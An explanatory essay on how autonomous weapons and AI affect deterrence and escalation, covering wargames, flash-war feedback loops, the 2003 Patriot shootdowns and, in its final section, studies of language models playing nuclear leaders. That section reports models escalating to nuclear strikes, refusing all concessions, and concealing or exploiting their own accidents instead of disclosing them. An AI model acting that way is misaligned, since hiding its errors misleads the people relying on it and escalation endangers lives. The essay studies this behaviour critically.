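When two machines exchange signals, a misreading may go uncorrected because there may be nobody watching. Fixed rules suit these exchanges well, however. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution on American and Chinese drones in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the resulting report urged Washington to take the lead in creating rules of the road to keep the two countries' uncrewed vehicles from colliding and setting off a wider confrontation. Machines can follow a rule about which vessel gives way without interpreting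 each other's intentions. A threat is harder to reduce to a rule because its meaning depends on what the sender will do next.

### RAND's wargame with "thinking machines"

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame on some of these problems. Wong explained in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the scenario made China the dominant regional power, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous systems and AI, and players could choose how autonomous their systems were. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

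The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy organisation, gives an account of the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was not very modern, so this had little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy. China only watched.
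3. Directed by its AI, China used a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China moved to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.
5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
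6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The Americans said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

RAND reports that players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. Handing the decision to fire to a machine leaves less room to back down, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Sacks also thinks openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could show determination. But it is hard to tell whether the signal worked at the Senkakus, because China may have had no plan to attack there. Missile defences fire only at incoming missiles, so making them autonomous posed little threat to China unless it attacked first.

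A warship also looks much the same in either setting, so the other side has to take the announcement on trust, and it may have reason to doubt it. According to an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because they risk escalation and because it is hard to see how advanced AI models work. A Chinese leader who shared that view could dismiss an American announcement as a bluff.

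The one-ship blockade shows the opposite difficulty. The American players could not tell whether a destroyer outside a port was a mild warning, a test of Japan's reaction or a poor plan. China became more aggressive after the blockade failed. When a human commander makes a baffling move, an opponent can usually ask what a person in that position might want. That question is less useful when software has recommended the move for reasons its own side may not understand.

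RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that deployed troops act as a "plate-glass window" that an attacker must break, an idea Sacks attributes to Snyder. The brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961 could not have held off the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for Washington to stay out. Destroying a garrison of robots would create less pressure to respond. Wong's recollection of the game fits this. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the mood changed sharply once people died in the game.

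Another RAND finding seems to conflict with this one. It suggests that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment. Perhaps the findings differ because allies mainly care whether the weapons can defend them, while enemies consider how the United States would react to losing them.

To explain the escalation, RAND looked at who made the decisions and who was physically exposed to attack. By this reasoning, escalation is less likely when people decide and machines take the losses, because people have time to intervene and losing a machine matters less than losing a person. It is much more likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack. In Johnson's reading of the game, if machines both decide and do the fighting, escalation remains more likely but mistakes seem less serious, though he calls this the most speculative part. The Sasakawa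 Peace Foundation places Japan and the United States near the safest combination and China near the most dangerous one.

Yet Japan and the United States, with the supposedly safer combination, were the first to kill anyone. They accepted the loss of a cargo ship, then decided that losing the aircraft was too much. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk, and so misjudged how much its opponents would tolerate. The Foundation also observes that Japan and the United States, by showing restraint, were left reacting to China, which largely decided when to escalate.

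This was a single exploratory game, and other players might have ignored the cargo ship or negotiated after the failed blockade. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on how the designers and players thought such future machines would act. RAND says that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Foundation's account, the turning points are a puzzling blockade and human decisions about how to respond to the loss of machines, and neither seems to depend much on speed. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones. That is plausible, but the recorded moves include no clear case of a machine failing to recognise a peace offer.

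### What uncrewed forces reveal about resolve

Sending people into danger is evidence of resolve because a government that cares little about a dispute would rather not do it. Drones are easier to lose, so even a half-hearted government may send them. CNAS (2016) ran a wargame with about a dozen scenarios and found that drones give states and armed groups ways to use force where they might otherwise have lacked the will or the resources. If that is right, an opponent can infer less about resolve from the arrival of a drone than from that of a pilot.

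Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned this reasoning in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed. She argued that low cost can strengthen a threat in a long conflict because it lets a government keep fighting. If a president threatens to bomb an armed group's bases for ten years, and doing so would mean losing pilots every month, the group may expect voters to end the campaign early. Drones avoid those losses, which makes the threat easier to believe. This advantage matters less in a crisis that may be over in a week. Officers answering a questionnaire also may not react as leaders do under a real threat.

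In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through similar crises in which the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone tended to respond with less force. This comparison isolates the effect of a crew better than RAND's game does, because RAND did not replay its scenario with crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, however, so his results don't show how removing human control would affect the response.

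The same pattern appeared in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared air strikes in response, then called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a nearby American plane with 35 people aboard but had chosen the drone. If he was telling the truth, Iran shot down the drone as a warning that it hoped would not start a war.

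The restraint that kept this crisis small would be a problem for a government relying on drones to protect something. If the United States promised to defend an island but stationed only drones there, an attacker who remembered 2019 might destroy them, expecting a mild response. The United States could threaten to treat each drone as if it had a crew, but the attacker would probably doubt that an American president would kill people over lost equipment. In RAND's game, China's opponents accepted one uncrewed loss but responded to the next by killing a submarine's crew, which suggests that the attacker could be wrong to expect restraint.

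A machine that advises leaders may also affect how determined they appear. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an American National Security Council run by AI with one run by people in a crisis exercise. The human council refused to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it escorted ships through China's blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down when it faced the human council, but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI council. The institute attributes the difference to how firmly each council acted. That could be right, but many decisions differed between the two playthroughs, and a cautious group of people might have had the same result as the AI.

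### Does existing deterrence theory still apply?

James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) argues that existing theories do not apply once AI and autonomous systems are involved. In his account, deterrence requires both sides to be rational. The adversary must also receive and understand the defender's threat and assurance, and believe that the defender can and will carry out the threat.

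A drone already in flight will usually fail to meet these conditions, but the people who launched it and the people deciding whether to confront it can still meet them. Sacks applies older theory to such a case, in which an attacker in crewed ships approaches a defender's naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel within a set distance. He classifies the outcome by whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has made the attacker understand what the weapons will do.

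| | Defender has got the message across | Defender has not got the message across |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons reliably attack at the line** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what crossing means | Single-side uncertainty: the attacker has to guess |
| **Weapons are unreliable or untested** | Tripwire bluff: the attacker believes in a reliability that does not exist | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows what will happen |

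Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable case because neither side has much hidden information. Schelling and Snyder would have recognised it, since a weapon with a fixed rule can serve as a tripwire, as the troops in West Berlin did. The brinkmanship case fits their theory less well. In Schelling's version, an opponent gives way because it knows that events could get out of control. An attacker who does not know that the blockade's weapons are unreliable has no such reason to turn back.

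Other theorists extend the old models instead of replacing them. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses how a government could commit itself to rules that turn its actual resolve into costly actions. Its examples include laws, automated systems that assess resolve and carry out the action themselves, and the American DEFCON alert levels, which link levels of threat to actions set in advance. The automated system is another way of making a commitment, and the signal is still meant for a government.

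Software can change without any visible sign, which is a harder problem for the older models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that standard models of costly signals treat each state's characteristics, such as its willingness to exploit an advantage, as fixed, while real governments change their leaders and aims. This objection applies more strongly to weapons. A navy might watch an autonomous patrol for six months and learn that it never fires on ships that turn back. A software update could then make that knowledge useless without the navy noticing.

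Johnson calls the debate largely theoretical and speculative, because nobody has yet seen how AI affects deterrence in the real world. In his Modern War Institute essay, he also accepts that uncertainty about an opponent's AI could make a government more cautious, which is an ordinary deterrent effect. His claim is therefore too broad. The existing theory still explains how to threaten a government that has not released its weapons. It explains much less about bargaining after release, when software may be one of the parties receiving messages and an attack may happen without a human decision.

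### Was the strike ordered?

That last possibility can change the meaning of an attack even when people on both sides are paying attention. Suppose that on any given day there is a 2% chance that a government orders a drone strike across a border, and a 0.5% chance that its drones carry one out without orders. If a strike happens, the probability that somebody ordered it is

2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 80%.

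The other side can reasonably treat the strike as a message. Now suppose the government deploys more drones with less reliable software, and the daily chance of an unordered strike rises to 4%. The probability that somebody ordered the strike falls to

2 ÷ (2 + 4) = about 33%.

The government is as willing to strike as before, and the damage may be the same, but a malfunction is now the most likely explanation for the strike. A leader who orders a single strike to show resolve may therefore fail to show it.

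The choice of target can restore some of a strike's meaning. If half of all ordered strikes hit a military headquarters, compared with 5% of unordered ones, the daily chance of an ordered strike on a headquarters is 1% and that of an unordered one is 0.2%. When a drone hits a headquarters, the probability that somebody ordered the strike is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or about 83%, even with the less reliable drones. A strike on a farmhouse would leave much more doubt about whether anyone ordered it.

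A government can exploit that doubt by ordering a strike and blaming the software. Some weapons would make this excuse easier to sustain. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* wargame describes long-range underwater drones as cheap, expendable and less attributable than crewed submarines. If one damaged a ship, the victim might first have to establish who owned it and then whether anyone had ordered the attack. Blaming the software may spare the government retaliation for the damage, but it also cancels any threat the strike was meant to convey, because a target that believes the strike was a malfunction has no reason to think the government is determined.

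Doubt about whether an attack was intended can also be useful to both sides. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution told The Record that after a cyberattack, people have to ask whether someone meant to do it or something failed. Working that out creates emotional distance and leaves room for more rational choices. The possibility that a drone malfunctioned might similarly give leaders a reason to wait and an excuse for not retaliating. It would be less likely to calm them if people had died or more drones were on the way.

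A government whose drones strike because of a malfunction will struggle to prove it, because a government that had ordered the strike would offer the same explanation. It could make its account more believable by grounding every drone of that type while engineers look for the fault. This would usually be easier for a government that wanted no strike than for one in the middle of a planned campaign. But a government that had ordered a single strike, and had already destroyed its target, could ground its drones just as easily.

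## How can automated forces escalate a conflict that nobody chose to widen?

When a drone strikes across a border by mistake, the two governments can argue about what happened before anyone shoots back, unless the weapons of the country that was hit return fire automatically. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes the fear of a "flash war", in which two automated forces respond to each other faster than people can step in. He links this fear to Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former Pentagon official who drew a lesson for war from a 2010 stock-market crash.

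A flash war could combine accidental and inadvertent escalation. A faulty sensor might set off the first shot, and the responses would follow rules that each government had approved without foreseeing how they would interact with the enemy's.

### Two sensible rules that feed each other

Imagine two navies whose drone boats face each other across a strait. Each navy programs its boats to answer an attack with 1.2 times as many drones as the attacker sent, because some will miss. The first navy's boats mistakenly detect an attack and launch ten drones. The second navy's boats answer with 12, and the first navy's then send about 14. Each full exchange, with one reply from each side, multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so ten exchanges multiply it by about 38.

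If the second navy had set its boats to answer with 0.8 times the force they received, each full exchange would multiply the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the fighting would slowly die down. The table shows how many drones the first navy launches after 1, 10 and 30 exchanges, if neither side runs out.

| First navy answers with | Second navy answers with | Effect of a full exchange | After 1 | After 10 | After 30 |
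|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | × 1.44 | 14 | 383 | About 563,000 |
| 1.2 times | 0.9 times | × 1.08 | 11 | 22 | 101 |
| 1.2 times | 0.8 times | × 0.96 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If the first navy answers each attack with 1.2 times what it received, the second must answer with less than about 0.83 times what it received for the exchange to shrink. Counting errors can also cause escalation. If both navies meant to match each attack exactly but their sensors overcounted by 20%, the attacks would grow by a factor of 1.44 each time both had replied.

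Something similar happened on Amazon in April 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs raised an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, even though one seller was undercutting the other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) uses the case as a harmless example of runaway interaction. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

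The booksellers had weeks to notice. If the navies' exchanges took a day each, a leader who needed thirty minutes to decide could stop the fighting after the first one. If each exchange took a minute and each navy had 1,000 drones, both would run out by the eleventh minute, 19 minutes before the leader reached a decision.

But speed is dangerous here only because the rules amplify force. At one exchange a minute, the navies in the table's last row would be down to three drones by the time the leader decided. Actual fighting would be less regular. An attack might destroy boats before they could fire back, which would slow the growth, or hit something one side valued far more than a boat, which would make the conflict worse.

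### Why people might not catch the error

Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist who favour banning autonomous weapons, worry most about swarms, which are groups of drones that software coordinates. In a severe crisis, two opposing swarms might operate close together. Each would have a split second to evade an attack or strike back before the other destroyed it, so sunlight glinting off metal could start a fight if the software classified it as a rocket flame. Neither side could test the encounter beforehand, because it could run its own software only against a guess at the enemy's.

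False alarms during the Cold War did not lead to war, partly because people had time to check them. In 1983 Petrov correctly judged an alert to be false; sunlight reflected off clouds had caused it. On another occasion someone accidentally fed a training tape into an early-warning system. Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries will give up that time for checking because the faster side has an advantage in battle. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react. He conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate.

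Governments might also choose aggressive rules for political reasons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by tightening the red lines in their drones' software. When the drones begin to fight, the leaders fear that loosening the rules would look weak. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but it gives a plausible reason why a government might set its reply at 1.2 and leave it there.

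Automation could also widen a war without any exchange of fire. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating the example of an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile launched from far away. If the launch failed, battle-management software might reassign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That would be reasonable if the only aim were to hit the target, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

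### The fear of losing quickly

Fast weapons could also push leaders towards war before any machine has fired. According to Altmann and Sauer, swarms would reward whoever attacks first because they put few of the attacker's people at risk, cost little, and are hard to stop when they come from many directions at once. A government that expects to lose its forces in the first hour of a war has a reason to attack first.

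A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure to strike first could become. Suppose a government values continued peace at 100, a war it starts at 60 and a war its enemy starts at 40. If the chance that the enemy attacks is *p*, waiting is worth 100 − 60*p* on average, so striking first is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Now suppose swarms raise the value of starting the war to 70 and cut the value of being attacked to zero. Waiting is then worth 100 − 100*p*, and striking first is better if *p* is above 30%. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each government a further reason to expect an attack.

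The side with slower forces might use nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that if automation gives one country a large conventional advantage, its rival may rely more on nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if better AI allowed the United States to win a war over Taiwan rapidly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

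Historical evidence gives some reason to doubt that such fears often start wars. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three interstate wars since 1816 that began because one side expected an imminent attack. Leaders have usually been reluctant to take the blame for starting a war. None of them faced a weapon that could defeat their forces in minutes, though some faced nuclear missiles that could destroy their cities in half an hour. Altmann and Sauer also don't expect the escalation mechanisms they describe to operate when only one side has autonomous weapons.

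### What the 2010 crash can and can't show

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9% within minutes and regained most of it in less than an hour. American regulators blamed much of the fall on a feedback between trading programs. A mutual fund was using software to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date). The software sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and so made the software sell faster. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. An enemy might similarly feed false cues to an automated force.

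The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The halt worked because every trader had to obey the exchange, but as Altmann and Sauer point out, no authority can impose a pause on two enemies. The exchanges also later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

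The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out. Trading firms had also set their own programs to pause after sharp price movements, without waiting for the exchange to act. A navy could likewise program its boats to stop after returning fire twice and wait for an officer to approve a third response, but it might lose them during the pause if the enemy's boats kept shooting. The trading firms' pauses also did harm by leaving fewer buyers in the market, and some shares briefly sold for a penny.

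### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crash involved no weapons, but automated defences have made fatal errors in war. American Patriot batteries, which can classify and engage aircraft and missiles automatically, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

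A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications gear to give it a wider picture of the sky. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. In the second case, US Central Command's investigation concluded that the Patriot operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

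The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and criticised its identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units and an operating style that relied heavily on automation. It also noted that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that misclassified one in 10,000 of those flights would produce about four false alarms, and in a crisis before any war, with no real attacks to detect, all its alarms would be false.

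These cases are good evidence that an automated defence can misclassify an aircraft and that its operators may not correct it. They aren't examples of a flash war, because the Tornado and the F/A-18 were on the same side as the Patriots and no opposing system responded. The Tornado was shot down even though a crew was in the loop, so adding a person may achieve little if that person has one minute to act, a single source of information and orders to trust it.

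### Hoover's "AI Gone Awry"

The Hoover Institution built a game to explore what people would do if such an error killed the other side's sailors. According to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's archive entry, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, officials, officers, business people and academics played it between August 2023 and November 2024. They faced rising tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and had to decide how to use a new AI tool. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) says Hoover designed the game to study how AI-enabled weapons affect crisis escalation.

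In the American version, players first advised the president whether to let the new weapon fire automatically. In the next briefing, they learned that the president had chosen fully automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. They then recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to an invasion.

Keating played a later version in the autumn of 2025, as one of China's top military leaders. His group had to decide whether to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. They turned it on but required a human order before it could fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing US soldiers. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Washington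 was close to a formal alliance with the island.

The designers wrote the misfire into the script, so the game gives no estimate of how likely one is. The crisis also did not move at machine speed. After one malfunction, people had days to make the choices that brought the two countries close to war. Human choices also largely determined the course of RAND's earlier wargame, although its designers blamed the speed of autonomous systems for inadvertent escalation. The more informative result may be that every group in Keating's session kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. But the players were not losing real ships while they deliberated, so their choices may not show what commanders would do in combat.

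### The case for automation

Some who warn about machine speed also think automation could make crises safer. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can process information quickly, pass on leaders' orders faithfully and reduce accidents, as it has in airliners and nuclear power plants. If software identified an approaching aircraft in two minutes instead of ten, a commander with half an hour to decide would have 28 minutes to think instead of 20.

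The commander gains from those minutes only by using them to check the software's output. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) relays a CNN report of an incident that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, a program that generates text, to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No autonomous weapon was involved, and people were supervising the model.

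Uncrewed forces can also wait before firing back. A destroyer captain who sees what might be a missile has to consider the 300 people aboard, whereas an uncrewed boat can take the hit and so confirm that the attack was real. Altmann and Sauer report the argument that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. In the example of the two navies, that would mean a reply well below 0.8, or none at all until an officer had reviewed the incident. President Trump's decision not to bomb Iran over a lost drone in 2019 suggests that leaders, too, find it easier to hold back when nobody has died.

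This argument conflicts with the fear that swarms will shoot early to avoid destruction. Which is right depends on what losses the owner can accept. A navy with 500 cheap boats can program each one to wait. But if those boats are its coast's only defense and one attack could destroy most of them, the navy will be tempted to program them to fire first.

Software may also follow a rule of restraint more consistently than frightened people do. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computerised combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that enforced a rule against firing on climbing aircraft might have saved the airliner. In the Tornado case, by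 contrast, the machine made the error and the people followed it.

One government can adopt such rules without waiting for the other. Breaking Defense reports that experts in the CNAS and Hoover tabletop game thought the United States and its allies should follow new safety protocols for uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated. The arithmetic of the two navies partly supports them, because one side's restraint can bring the product below 1. But if China's systems answered with twice what they received, the American side would have to answer with less than half of what it received.

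No war between two autonomous forces has yet tested either view. The autonomous drones reported in Ukraine attacked soldiers, a truck and a petrol station, none of which could respond with an automated attack. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes claims about AI and escalation for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. In a 2023 experiment, CSIS researchers presented 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, with a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Some players knew how far the rival had integrated AI into its forces and some did not. Each chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options.

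The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and none used military force alone. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. But with only 29 players, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also tested how people act when they are unsure about a rival's AI, and no autonomous weapons exchanged fire.

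CSIS adds that wars are so rare that a warning system trained on past events would probably treat a surge in reconnaissance flights as routine, which would reduce false alarms but risk missing a real attack. It also thinks senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm. But a flash war could still start if leaders had only approved automatic return fire for the boats in the strait.

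## Do AI models back down in simulated crises?

The drone boats in the strait follow fixed rules and cannot read a threat. A large language model can read an ultimatum and reply to it, so researchers have had such models play national leaders in invented crises. These games show how the models respond to threats, though they do not test fielded weapons.

A model in a simulated crisis can receive a message, usually interprets it sensibly and can change what its side does next, but it has no country or family to lose. What it acts to protect depends on its training and the prompt (the written instructions that set up the game).

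Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play a wargame without human oversight and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Rivera's models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and that Lamparth's could be more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

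### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much longer experiment for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played against each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

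Each turn, every model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then produced a signal, which announced what it would do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice until the turn was over.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

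Accidents could also change a move. Once a side chose a nuclear-level action, even one as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learned that the move was unintended.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though losing sides sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action the models took in the tournament was returning to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of moves.

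| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Turns on which action roughly matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it launched an all-out nuclear strike | None | 1 of 14, by choice | 2 of 14, both by accident |

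Opponents seldom retreated after a threat. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the opponent's next move, and after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but his count of conditional threats treats a threat as a failure even if the opponent merely stayed at the same level. The figures therefore measure compellence (making an opponent retreat) more than deterrence (keeping it from escalating). Payne also gives no rate of de-escalation after non-nuclear moves, so readers cannot tell whether the threats made retreat more or less likely.

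### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 played in six of them. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one and lost all four against other models. In games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. While losing a contest over mineral deposits, it justified a nuclear strike on the last turn by noting that there was "no future turn to recover".

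Rival models' forecasts of GPT-5.2's actions lagged behind its behavior. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. Its assessment treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's caution came from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and may reward the less aggressive ones. On this view, training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, and a deadline could push it over. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadlines also came with different stories, which makes the effect of time pressure hard to isolate. Players in one deadline scenario read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when a regime faced destruction.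 But the mineral contest contained no such language, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both games it played there.

### The 95% figure and the all-out strikes

Accounts of the study use its best-known figure, 95%, to describe different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Live Science's headline, *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, refers to strikes.

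Payne's paper reports that both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and that 20 games also reached what Payne calls tactical use. However, the second count includes every action scored at 450 or above, and two of those actions are threats of an all-out strike, with no weapon fired. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat without the full consequences of nuclear war. Actual nuclear use may therefore have been somewhat less common than 95%, though still very common.

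The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models chose all three all-out strikes. Gemini chose one, on turn 4 of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy attack. The main text shows that the other two happened because the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choices to the top rung. In one game GPT-5.2 had selected a final warning, one rung below an all-out strike, and in the other a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, three rungs below. Several of the paper's notes wrongly list both all-out strikes as GPT-5.2's choices.

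The moves GPT-5.2 chose were still extreme, since the tactical campaign meant firing several nuclear weapons. But the paper describes both accidental strikes as annihilating Gemini on the last turn, so GPT-5.2's winning record under deadlines is probably partly due to chance.

### How the models reasoned about accidents

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. After an accident, the prompts invited the model responsible to tell its opponent, but none did. Some tried to exploit the error instead. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably, which could be useful. Claude, by contrast, wrote that one of its accidents might have revealed its reluctance to deliberately escalate.

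Models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate moves. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2's assessment mentioned the opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

The inference may often have been sound, though. When Claude chose actions above 200 on Payne's scale, it went beyond its own signal 60 to 70% of the time, while the chance of an accident was never more than 15%. Even if accidents accounted for 15 of those 60 percentage points, Claude would have intended three-quarters of the surprises. An opponent that assumed intent would usually have been right, and would have had little reason to believe Claude if it had blamed an accident. The silence is harder to defend, because trying a public statement carried no penalty.

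### Could a player gain by giving way?

Payne is puzzled that the models made no concessions. He suggests that training may teach them to escalate but not to surrender, or that they may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of his simulation are a simpler explanation.

On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores. If the opponent launches a full conventional assault, which scores 80, a player that returns to its starting positions (0) faces a gap of 80. A player that pulls back from its advanced positions (−53) faces a gap of 133 and loses about two-thirds more territory. Lower levels of fighting reduced military losses, but a concession did nothing to stop the opponent from attacking again on the next turn.

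The players could not settle, either. One of the eight concessions included a ceasefire proposal, but the appendix lists no rule that let the other side accept it and end the game. A game ended when one side had gained enough territory, when one surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or when time ran out, in which case the side with more territory won. Some games began with one side slightly behind, so if both players had proposed a ceasefire on every turn, that side would have lost when time ran out.

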